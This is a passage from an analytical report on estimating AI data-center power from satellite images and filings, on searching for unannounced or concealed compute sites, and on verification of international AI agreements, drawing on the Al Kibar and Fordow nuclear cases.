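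Epoch AI's estimate of 350 MW also came before the filing. SpaceX gave no figure for January, so nobody can check the estimate exactly. It lies between the 239 MW of IT power needed for the first cluster and the 490 MW needed for both, which is reasonable for a site where the second cluster was still being installed. More importantly, Epoch AI was right that the site was far below a gigawatt.

Epoch AI calculated its current IT power figures for October 2025, April 2026 and June 2026 from the filing, so comparing them with the filing does not test their accuracy. The June figure, for example, is 946 MW, which is the 830 MW total for all three phases multiplied by 1.14.

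Epoch AI checked the June figure against the equipment on site. The cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, which are 10 and 5 percent below the figure from the filing. The analysts already knew what total to expect, so this agreement deserves less weight than a blind estimate. The image was still useful because it showed that most of the necessary equipment had arrived, while SpaceX had only said that it expected to complete the expansion. Earlier in June, Epoch AI had listed the expansion as a forecast for July 1.

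By November 30, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW of IT power, which made the site the largest on its list again, ahead of New Carlisle. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 1.5 GW of facility power, the level Musk had promised for April. In November 2025, Epoch AI had forecast that the site would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Its latest estimate is 1.475 million, 5 percent higher.

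### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026: Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Prometheus, Stargate Abilene and a Microsoft campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, the subject of Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Epoch AI now publishes IT power instead, so the table converts its figures using a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon's site and 1.4 for the rest.

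| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later figures for facility power | Delay | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 750 MW in February, 1,090 MW on March 23 | About 2 months | Epoch AI, from images and typical build times |
| Colossus 2 | February | 690 MW on April 6, 1,320 MW by June 15 | 1 to 4 months | SpaceX, plus Epoch AI's equipment estimates |
| Fayetteville | March, "borderline" | 450 MW in March, 890 MW since June | More than 8 months | Epoch AI |
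| Prometheus | May | 950 MW on November 30 | More than 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 870 MW on September 10, 1,150 MW on November 1 | About 3 months | Oracle for September, Epoch AI for November |

All five forecasts were too early. Three of the sites had probably passed 1 GW by the end of November. Fayetteville had not, even assuming a peak PUE of 1.5, the top of Epoch AI's usual range. Prometheus would have just reached 1 GW under the same assumption.

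Epoch AI defines each milestone as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold, so its forecasts should tend to be early. But in November 2025 it wrote that the sites would "likely" pass 1 GW on this schedule, and most readers would have taken the dates as its best guesses.

The outcomes in the table are also less certain than they appear. Only SpaceX and Oracle supplied their own figures. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI dated the buildings that decide the outcome by how long earlier ones had taken to open, so the table compares one Epoch AI estimate with another. An error in the typical build time could affect both.

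Oracle's disclosures about Abilene are the best test of dates, and they revealed two opposite errors by Epoch AI. In one, its database counted four buildings as running in April 2026, but Oracle posted on April 22 that 200 MW was operational, which is only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI's power estimate of 206 MW for two buildings was almost exactly right. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from outside in March, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. An Epoch AI report published on April 17 gave Abilene's operating capacity as 0.3 GW, according to *Elliot Stewart*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of its authors. That is about right for the facility power of two buildings.

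Epoch AI moved its date for Buildings 7 and 8 at Abilene from July to November. In June, it expected no new capacity at the site until November 1, when all four remaining buildings would be running. But Oracle announced on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings to its customer. Buildings 5 and 6 were therefore ready at least seven weeks earlier than Epoch AI had expected.

Part of Epoch AI's forecast error at Prometheus comes from a change in which buildings it counted. In January 2026, it expected the site to have more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, as GlobeSt reported. In April, after talking to an industry expert who knew the project, it removed five ordinary data centers and one tent from the total.

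That doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because Epoch AI kept cutting its figures after the change. In September it estimated that Prometheus had reached 562 MW of IT power on August 1 and forecast 785 MW by October 30. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gave only 471 MW on October 2, and the site had 676 MW at the end of November. Meta is putting up tents, leased halls and ordinary buildings across a business park, which makes it harder to tell which structures are finished, connected and part of the project.

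Epoch AI also forecast far too much power for a single building. Its *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power at the Wisconsin campus by late 2027, in four buildings of about a gigawatt each. Epoch AI warned that this projection was more speculative than its other estimates. Epoch AI now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the campus's first phase, or about 440 to 520 MW of facility power. Its projection for the whole campus has changed much less, to between 2.7 and 3.2 GW in May 2028.

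### Predictions by other analysts

SemiAnalysis was right about the delay at Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific had promised 250 MW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's September table lists 67 MW of IT power for December 31 and first shows more than 250 MW in July 2026.

Ontiveros and colleagues predicted that xAI's capacity for a single training cluster would pass Anthropic's by the third quarter of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, New Carlisle had 398 MW of IT power at that point, while Colossus 2 had nothing running until October and did not take the lead until June 2026. The prediction could be right only if one counts both Colossus sites as a single cluster and includes halls still waiting for chips.

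Their forecast of xAI's power supply was more accurate. They thought xAI would probably order enough turbines to bring its total above 1.5 GW, though they gave no date. By August 2026, the turbines at Southaven alone had a capacity of 1.771 GW, according to state records that Gauld and colleagues used.

Those records also allow a check on Cleanview, which had counted 59 turbines at Southaven in mid-May and estimated their capacity at about 1.3 GW. xAI removed none before August 18, so if the count was right, xAI added ten to reach the 69 on the state's list. For Cleanview's capacity estimate to be right too, those ten would need to average 47 MW, more than the 35 MW turbines SemiAnalysis had reported there. If the new turbines were 35 MW, the original 59 had a capacity of about 1.42 GW, and Cleanview's estimate was 8 or 9 percent too low.

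SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* covers 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were due to open by June 30, 2026 according to its partner IIR Energy. It compares SynMax's forecasts from September 8, 2025 with the projects' reported opening dates.

| Announced date | Projects | Late, as SynMax expected | Average slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 11 (92%) | 282 days |
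| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 31 (79%) | 106 days |
| Anywhere before its median date | 100 | 66 (66%) | 192 days |

Half of the 11 GW opened on time, so predicting that every project would be late would have been right for half the capacity. SynMax's warnings were much more accurate than that for the 12 projects with the least plausible dates. The projects in its middle group are more informative because their dates were possible but optimistic, and most still slipped.

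SynMax evaluated its own forecasts, and outsiders need access to its platform to check them. The first two groups should add up to the third, but they contain 51 projects rather than 100. SynMax mentions a 90-day margin, which may explain the difference, but does not say how it applied the margin. The reported opening dates are usually accurate only to the quarter, so a nine-month delay is much easier to confirm than a three-month one.

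These cases suggest that satellite images are more reliable for estimating equipment than for predicting when it will first be used. The chiller count at Colossus 2, the turbine estimate at Southaven and the estimated power per building at Abilene were all within about 16 percent of later figures. The forecast dates were often wrong by months, and capacity at a fast-growing site can double in a few months.

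### The sites that disclose the most

Nearly all of these comparisons involve large American sites, and much of the evidence comes from disclosures required by American rules. SpaceX had to describe Colossus 2 because it was selling shares, Oracle reports to investors every quarter, and Mississippi required a list of turbines. Analysts also had more documents about these sites when they made their estimates, so the estimates are probably more accurate than they would be for a site known only from images.

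Estimates can be unstable when a site is less well documented, as with Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI has published two figures for the campus's IT power in March 2026: 42 MW in the database entry and 150 MW in the September table. Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, so it has never had to publish a filing like SpaceX's that could resolve the discrepancy.

The choice of sites creates another bias. Epoch AI finds data centers mainly through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, so a site that nobody has mentioned is unlikely to enter its database and can't count as a miss. SynMax's test gives a rough idea of how much a list can leave out, even in the United States. About 10 GW of data-center capacity opened by June 2026, and 5.3 GW of it came from projects that were not in SynMax's database the previous September.

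## Searching for unannounced data centers

Measuring a known data center is easier than finding an unannounced one. At a known site, the analyst can assume that the boxes with fans beside the hall cool computers, and a mistake leads to a wrong power estimate. In a search, the analyst has to decide whether each building in the images is a data center, and nearly all of them are not.

High-resolution images are too expensive for most searches for unannounced data centers. The contiguous United States has about 7.7 million square kilometers of land. Photographing all of it once would cost about $115 million at $15 per square kilometer, the lowest rate for high-resolution images. Free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show chillers or generators. Searchers outside government therefore need a way to narrow the area first.

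### From a news item to a building

Analysts usually use written information to narrow the search area. After The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts read that some were in Madison County, north of Jackson. The county covers about 1,900 square kilometers, or about 1/4,000 of the area of the contiguous United States. In Google Earth, the analysts saw a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings on it that could have been data centers. They compared the buildings with an aerial image of an Amazon data center in Indiana, and the designs matched.

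Matching designs can reveal buildings that a search for cooling equipment would miss, such as Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside. The method works only for companies that repeat a design and have at least one known building. It would not have found Colossus 1, which xAI put in a former Electrolux factory.

Analysts also find other data centers near known ones, because data centers cluster near big power lines and fiber networks. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When its analysts can't find a building in images, they use AI tools to search for documents, and often find a precise address in a permit.

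Public records of planned data centers can be sparse even in the United States. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that these projects do not appear in public queues that anyone can download, as planned power plants do. Developers also often work through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that hidden sites could be found partly through the public statements and private documents of companies that supply data centers with specialized equipment other than chips.

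### Clymer's classifier

Software can examine far more buildings than a person can. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that distinguishes images of data centers from images of other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

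Four sites are too few to establish much. A classifier that finds half of such small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results fit a detection limit of 4 MW as well as one of 10 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites behind it. If there were only 10, a classifier that misses one site in four on average would have a 6 percent chance of finding them all. They also don't describe the images Clymer used for training. Nor do they report how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centers, which is the error rate that matters most in a wide search.

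*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test on free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images. It uses 18,756 image tiles, each 600 m wide and centered on a facility such as an airport, a power plant or a data center, to measure how well seven image-recognition models can tell ten types of facility apart. The training and test sites are in separate blocks of land 200 km wide, so a model can't score well just by recognizing a familiar area.

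The best model scored 77.6 percent for data centers. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "data center" labels that are right) with recall (the share of real data centers it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, the model missed 22 percent of the data centers, and 22 percent of the tiles it labeled as data centers showed something else. That is a good result for images in which a data hall may be only 10 pixels wide. But the test was much easier than a search, because every tile had infrastructure at its center. The models were never tested on telling data centers apart from furniture warehouses or shopping malls. The locations also came from OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, so the test included only data centers that somebody had already found.

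### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a million large buildings and that 20 of them are unannounced AI data centers. A classifier finds all 20 but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the other buildings. The share of flagged buildings that are real data centers is

Real share = real sites found ÷ (real sites found + false alarms) = 20 ÷ (20 + 1,000) = 2%

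The classifier labels 99.9 percent of buildings correctly, but 98 percent of the buildings it flags are false positives. Its F1 score would be about 4 percent.

A second sign can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that 18 of the 20 data centers have rows of backup generators, compared with 1 in 100 other buildings. If that 1-in-100 rate also holds for the falsely flagged buildings, only 10 false alarms remain, and 18 of the 28 candidates are real. However, the search then misses the two data centers without generators.

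The second sign helps much less if the same buildings tend to have both. A classifier that looks for cooling equipment will often flag hospitals and factories, which are also more likely than most buildings to have generators. If a fifth of the falsely flagged buildings have generators, 200 false alarms remain, and only 8 percent of the remaining candidates are data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, because a data center that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. The two kinds of evidence come from separate sources but are less independent than they say, since a factory with a lot of cooling equipment usually has a large electricity bill too. The daily pattern of demand is more informative than its size, because a data center's load is high and nearly flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at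 night. However, cold stores, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, and the analyst needs the utility's cooperation to see the records.

Infrared images might show the same steadiness without the utility's help. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. An analyst could check for this by comparing images from HotSat-2's noon and midnight passes, after correcting for the sun's heat on the roof.

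Searching only for new buildings would also reduce false alarms. If 3 percent of the million buildings went up in 2024 or later, the classifier would mistakenly flag about 30 buildings instead of 1,000. Comparing recent images with free archive images is a cheap way to identify new buildings, but this search would miss AI chips in older ones.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on how the candidates are checked. Buying a sharp image of each one at $375 would cost $375,000, and reviewing the images at half an hour each would take one analyst 500 hours. A government could easily manage that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using satellite images to choose suspect sites for inspection, but few states would accept 1,000 inspections of hospitals and factories to find 20 data centers.

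Some apparent false alarms may be unlisted AI data centers, because no list is complete. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) addresses a similar problem in classifying data centers from records of their power, cooling and rack density. Its method learns from sites with public evidence of AI use and treats the rest as unknown rather than as non-AI. Anyone measuring a satellite classifier's false-alarm rate would need to treat unlisted sites the same way, or check a sample of the alarms by hand.

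### When a site starts to look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten analyzed how data centers become less visible at smaller sizes, using the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW. The counts in the last column are 2023 estimates by Pilz and Heim and cover all data centers, not just those for AI.

| Power | H100-equivalents | Cooling outside | Where else it appears | Data centers this size or larger |
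|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly on much larger buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | No separate estimate |
| 100 kW | 100 | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The clue to a 10 MW data center is how much cooling the building has for its size. Such a data center can fit into 2,000 square meters, so it has to remove 5,000 watts of heat per square meter, while an ordinary office has to remove very roughly 100 watts. Among US commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A group of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore unusual. But 3 percent of the country's almost six million commercial buildings is still about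 175,000, so a search would also have to consider the number and size of the towers.

A 1 MW data center can use the same chillers as a hotel, which would look ordinary on a medium-sized commercial building. A 100 kW data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units look like those of a shop. Aerial photographs, though sharper than satellite images, would not help identify a facility of this size because it has no distinctive visible features.

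A 10 MW data center would be harder to identify if the operator used air-cooled chillers, as Crusoe did at Abilene on a far larger scale. With 1.8 MW of cooling per chiller and a cooling overhead of 1.1, seven chillers would be enough for 10 MW of IT power. A big hospital or factory could have that many, so the data center would stand out only if its building were small.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis by Clymer. That analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles, and they regard deliberate concealment as a large uncertainty.

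Proposed agreements differ widely in how small a site they would require inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten list a proposal by Anthony Aguirre to prohibit systems above 10²⁰ operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, the limit is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 50 MW by the same rule of thumb, and a site that size should be visible from space. A proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues sets the limit ten times lower, at about 5 MW, which is in the range where Clymer's sample had no sites. A third proposal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of anything above 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 23 kW, so overhead images would not help find them.

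### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Most of what is missing from Epoch AI's database is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden, although 404 Media described the project as a hunt for "hidden" data centers. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its first 13 sites had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 15 million. By September 2026, it had 86 sites and estimated its coverage at 44 percent. On December 3, the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

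The interval is wide, so many sites could be missing. In late November, the 99 sites that Epoch AI covered had 15.7 GW of IT power. If the rest of the world's AI chips provide the same computing capacity per megawatt, the missing sites have about 18 GW, with a range of 4 to 37 GW across the interval.

Epoch AI's rules exclude many publicly known sites. With some exceptions, it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it generally prioritizes the largest. Many sites below 100 MW are therefore missing, and together they could hold a lot of chips.

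The growth of the database also suggests the remaining sites are mostly small. The 73 sites added by September 2026 raised coverage by 29 percentage points, or 0.4 points per site. The next 13 raised it by 2 points, or 0.15 per site. At that rate, covering the rest would take about 350 more sites. This is only a rough guide, because global computing capacity was growing at the same time and the uncertainty in each coverage estimate is much larger than 2 points.

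Chip sales provide separate evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced about 78 percent of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, so many chips with known owners are still missing from the map.

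Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because a million H100s in one place would rank third in the world by computing capacity on Epoch AI's list and need about 1,450 MW of IT power, more than any site on the list has. The missing chips are therefore much more likely to be spread across many smaller buildings.

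## What hidden and disguised sites still reveal

Most data centers missing from public lists are in plain sight, but a government breaking an AI agreement might put one inside a mountain, on the seabed or in an old factory. Hiding the site would not reduce the heat its computers produce. A site drawing 100 MW of electricity must release about 100 MW of heat into air, water or the ground for as long as it runs.

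### Where 100 MW of heat can go

If water carries the heat away, the flow it takes is

Water flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × temperature rise)

Warming a cubic meter of water by 1 °C takes 4.18 megajoules. If the water warms by 10 °C, carrying away 100 MW of heat takes about 2.4 cubic meters per second, or 207,000 cubic meters a day.

Cooling with air takes far more room. If the air warmed by 10 °C, about 8,300 cubic meters would have to flow through every second. At 5 meters per second, that flow needs 1,700 square meters of intake openings and about the same area for exhaust.

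A buried data center still needs an outlet for its heat, because heat soaks into rock slowly. Absorbing 100 MW for a year would take roughly 10 square kilometers of tunnel wall kept 20 °C warmer than the surrounding rock.

A site with its own gas plant releases even more heat. If the plant turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, generating 100 MW releases another 150 MW as heat.

A satellite may still fail to detect the heat. Adding 100 MW of heat to a river carrying 10 cubic meters per second warms it by 2.4 °C once the water has mixed. A river ten times larger warms by only 0.24 °C, so an analyst would have to detect the warm plume near the outfall. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because their chips give off so much heat. That is too optimistic, since an infrared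 camera images an outfall, a vent or a roof rather than the chips.

Different kinds of site leave different traces:

| Site | During construction | While running | Most useful sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Excavated rock, tunnel entrances | Vents, power lines, warm outfalls | Optical, then thermal |
| Reused factory | New cooling equipment and cables | Fans, steam, heat at night | Sharp optical, thermal |
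| Covered equipment | Units not yet under their cover | Air openings, warm exhaust | Archive optical, thermal |
| Underwater | Shipyards, cable-laying ships | Maintenance ships, a steady hum | Optical and radar, underwater microphones |
| Many small sites | Ordinary building work | A few chillers at each | Sharp optical, with power records |

### Underground sites

At the power density of Colossus 1's main building, 100 MW of IT power needs about 2 hectares of floor space. Digging a cavern of that area, 10 m high, would produce about 210,000 cubic meters of rock, which would take up roughly 50% more space once broken. Piled 5 m deep, the broken rock would cover about 6 hectares, or more than 600 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so even free images might show it.

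A heap of excavated rock shows that somebody dug a large hole, but not why. The Times of Israel's *Suspicious site near Lebanon border 'warrants inspection'* describes a site in Syria that analysts suspected of housing an underground reactor. Satellite images showed large amounts of excavated limestone and efforts to conceal the digging. The analysts thought groundwater could have cooled a reactor without any surface equipment, and a 2012 image showed a drilling rig that could have reached that water. Their evidence justified an inspection but didn't establish that a reactor was there.

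An old mine might need little new digging, so its entrances, vents and power supply would matter more to an analyst. Moving 8,300 cubic meters of air per second through shafts 5 m wide, at 10 meters per second, would take about 42 shafts, so a 100 MW site would more likely use water for cooling. The analyst would then look for cooling towers, a pumping station or pipes to a river. A large power line that ends at a hillside with no visible customer is also suspicious. If the cable is underground, its trench is visible only until the builders fill it in.

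Scher and Thiergart also consider geophysical sensing, which can detect vibration and other signs of underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten note that concealment can suppress these signals, and they don't estimate the smallest site that the signals could reveal.

### Reused factories and covered equipment

Colossus 1 was never secret, but it shows how little warning a reused building gives. The former Electrolux factory already had walls, a roof and an 8 MW grid supply. Epoch AI dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared, and estimates that the site had 139 MW of IT power by September 2, 131 days later.

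The equipment outside the factory still revealed the data center. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the factory's 8 MW could have supplied only about 4,000 H100s, so xAI had to add turbines, substations and rows of chillers. It later replaced the chillers with cooling towers, and by February 2026 no working chillers remained, so an analyst who tracked only chillers would have concluded that the site was closing down.

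A steelworks or smelter may already have a power supply of 100 MW or more, so converting it to a data center might not require changes to the substation. Its cooling equipment would probably still change, because furnaces lose much of their heat through flue gas and hot metal, whereas servers need a steady supply of cool liquid or air. Comparing images from before and after the conversion can show which fans and towers are new.

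An undeclared cluster could also be hidden inside a declared data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the design of data centers for hidden rooms, much as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check the design of nuclear plants. From above, the only clue might be more cooling and power than the declared chips need.

A screen or false roof can stop an analyst from counting chillers, but it has to let air through. Images taken at an angle may show the openings in its sides, and thermal images taken at night may show which openings are warm. Images from before the cover was installed may show the chillers themselves. Amazon's standard design has no visible fans, so their absence alone is not evidence of concealment. Some arms-control treaties forbid deliberate concealment that impedes monitoring, so the cover itself could violate such a treaty.

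### Data centers on the seabed

Underwater data centers are sealed steel capsules, or pods, that lose their heat to the sea. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW, and its servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. In September 2026, James Teague and two colleagues examined whether a state could use such pods to train a large model in secret, in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

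An underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 MW, would need 75 to 100 pods at 2 MW each, which is more than any fully submerged pod is known to have drawn. The pods would be spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Power is not a serious obstacle, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and cooling is easier than on land.

Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many interruptions need only a restart, but some require a technician to clean or replug an optical connection. A state could install spare chips and connections instead, but that would be expensive and slow.

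The researchers estimated how much the heat would warm the sea surface with

Warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

If natural variation can hide up to 0.3 °C of warming, a current of 0.17 meters per second is enough to hide the heat from a 200 MW cluster that is 100 m wide, assuming the heat mixes through the top 10 m of water. Most coastal currents are faster than that. In nearly still water, a 150 MW cluster would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when a warm upper layer limits mixing. Thermal detection is therefore unlikely outside shallow, calm water.

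The formula may understate what a satellite could find, because it treats the heat as evenly spread, while a real plume could have warmer patches. A pod also stays in one place, so averaging 25 clear images of it would cut random variation to a fifth. However, two Landsat satellites, each passing every 16 days, would need more than six months to collect that many images, even without cloud.

Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers' hum at 100 or 120 hertz. The researchers put the range at 5 to 20 km, so the microphones would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which are 22 km wide. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so confirming a detection would probably take a sonar survey of the seabed.

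An undersea cluster would be much easier to notice during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and satellites can watch their shipyards. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster needs. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can reveal a ship that has switched its transponder off. Monitors would miss a cable laid before they started watching, but repair ships would probably need to return repeatedly.

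Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Deliveries and staff at an industrial building attract little attention, and technicians can reach the machines. A site on land may be easier to detect once it is running, but its construction is much less conspicuous than construction on the seabed.

### Computing split among small sites

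Scher and Thiergart expect 100,000 chips in one place to be detectable, but they warn that 20 sites with 5,000 chips each could train a model together. They think a government could easily afford to split the chips this way, even if it made training 30 percent more expensive. Each site would need about 6 MW, the demand of roughly 5,500 American homes.

Having more sites also gives monitors more chances. If they have a probability q of finding each site, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding at least one of n sites is

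1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If monitors had a 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 disguised sites, and the searches were independent, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site were 2 percent, that would fall to 33 percent. The searches wouldn't be fully independent, because a disguise that works at one site may work at all of them. But once monitors found one site, they could look for others with the same design, as Epoch AI did with Amazon's buildings in Mississippi.

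Some of these clusters might not need new buildings. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, enough to power 5,000 H100s. If the chips replaced ordinary servers, the building's exterior might not change, and monitors would have to rely on inspections, informants or records of chip sales.

### Al Kibar

Two secret nuclear plants show how such evidence has worked in practice. Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, with help from North Korea. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007, before it was finished.

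The builders of Syria's Al Kibar reactor had disguised it well. North Korea's similar reactor at Yongbyon has a cooling tower and a tall ventilation stack, but Al Kibar had neither. It could discharge warm water into the river instead of using a cooling tower, its air intakes were behind structures along one wall, and a false roof hid the place for a stack. In *Syria's Short Stack*, Acton (2008) admitted that the disguise had misled him into arguing that the building, if it was a reactor, couldn't be close to completion because it had no stack.

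American intelligence found the building in 2005 but didn't know its purpose until 2007, according to Ogle Earth (2008), a blog summarizing a report based on talks with US officials. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* likewise reports that officials received the decisive information in spring 2007.

The decisive evidence came from another country's intelligence service. Hayden (2008), then the CIA's director, said in *Director's Remarks at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council* that a foreign partner's report first identified the building as a reactor. He added that his analysts would soon have worked it out anyway, because they already considered the building suspicious and the Syrians laid large cooling pipes to the river that spring. Nobody can test that claim, because the report arrived at about the same time as the pipes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control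 researcher, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) that he was inherently suspicious of such heroic accounts by the agency.

Private analysts located the site only after the bombing, when leaks from officials had told them what to look for. For *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, Albright and Brannan (2007) searched a commercial image of a long stretch of the Euphrates taken on August 10, four weeks before the raid. They found a square building about 47 m on each side, close to the size of the Yongbyon reactor building, and what looked like a pumping station on the riverbank 780 m away. An older image on Google Earth showed the building without the pumping station, and they thought the building's purpose would have been very difficult to determine from that image.

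Syria denied that the building was a reactor. It argued that the site lacked enough electricity and treated water, according to SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*. The new Syrian government later let inspectors excavate. In August 2026 the inspectors confirmed that the buried cooling system was consistent with a reactor, Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*.

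Albright and Brannan estimated the reactor's heat output at 20 to 25 MW, about the same as 14,000 to 17,000 H100s. Even though the disguised site was that large and stood in open desert, no one could identify it from images alone for at least 20 months after American intelligence spotted it.

### Fordow

Iran dug its Fordow uranium-enrichment plant into a mountain near Qom. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France made the site public, and American officials said that intelligence services had been watching it for several years.

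Satellite images could show the tunneling, but a tunnel on a military base has many possible uses. The officials said they had waited until they were confident of this tunnel's purpose, and they have never fully described the secret sources behind that confidence. As with Al Kibar, private analysts identified the site in commercial images only after governments had drawn attention to it.

Fordow's heat would have been little help in detecting it. Its design called for about 3,000 centrifuges, which probably needed no more than a few megawatts, roughly what 2,000 H100s use. A 100 MW data center in the same mountain would need much larger cooling and power equipment, so its heat would be easier to detect.

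### How large a secret site could be

Both plants are famous because somebody exposed them, so they can't show how often concealment succeeds. Syria also hid about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, which needed no power or cooling, at another site. After the new government reported the site in July 2026, IAEA inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material. Switched-off AI chips would be just as hard to find from above.

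Epoch AI argues that large data centers can be found because their massive chillers are hard to hide. Its experience is with companies that weren't trying to hide their data centers, but the amount of heat the largest sites must remove supports the argument. Removing a gigawatt of heat takes 24 cubic meters of water per second, the flow of a small river, or 83,000 cubic meters of air per second. A state might disguise the purpose of such a site for a while, but it could hardly keep other governments from noticing a site that large.

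Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They rate satellites as partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 and ineffective against one of 10,000. These are judgments, not test results, but the Al Kibar case is consistent with them.

The two views are compatible because they concern sites of different sizes. At Colossus 2's efficiency and a peak PUE of 1.4, a gigawatt of facility power supports about 840,000 H100-equivalents. The main uncertainty is about sites with between 100,000 and 840,000 H100-equivalents, for which neither nuclear case is much of a guide.

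More efficient chips will make the same amount of computing easier to hide. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 85 MW of IT power. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt improving by about 1.6 times a year. After five years at that rate, the same capacity would need only about 8 MW. That is below the 10 MW threshold at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find even undisguised sites.

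## Government satellites and the rule against interference

A state that checks an agreement from space depends on the other side not to disable its satellites or hide what they could photograph. The United States and the Soviet Union promised each other not to do either in 1972, and several proposals for AI agreements borrow from those promises.

### How spy satellites became acceptable

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, whom it regarded as spies. In May 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and that August the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite. Soviet diplomats argued at the United Nations that satellite photography was illegal, like the U-2 flights. They dropped the objection in 1963, after the Soviet Union had launched its own photographic satellites.

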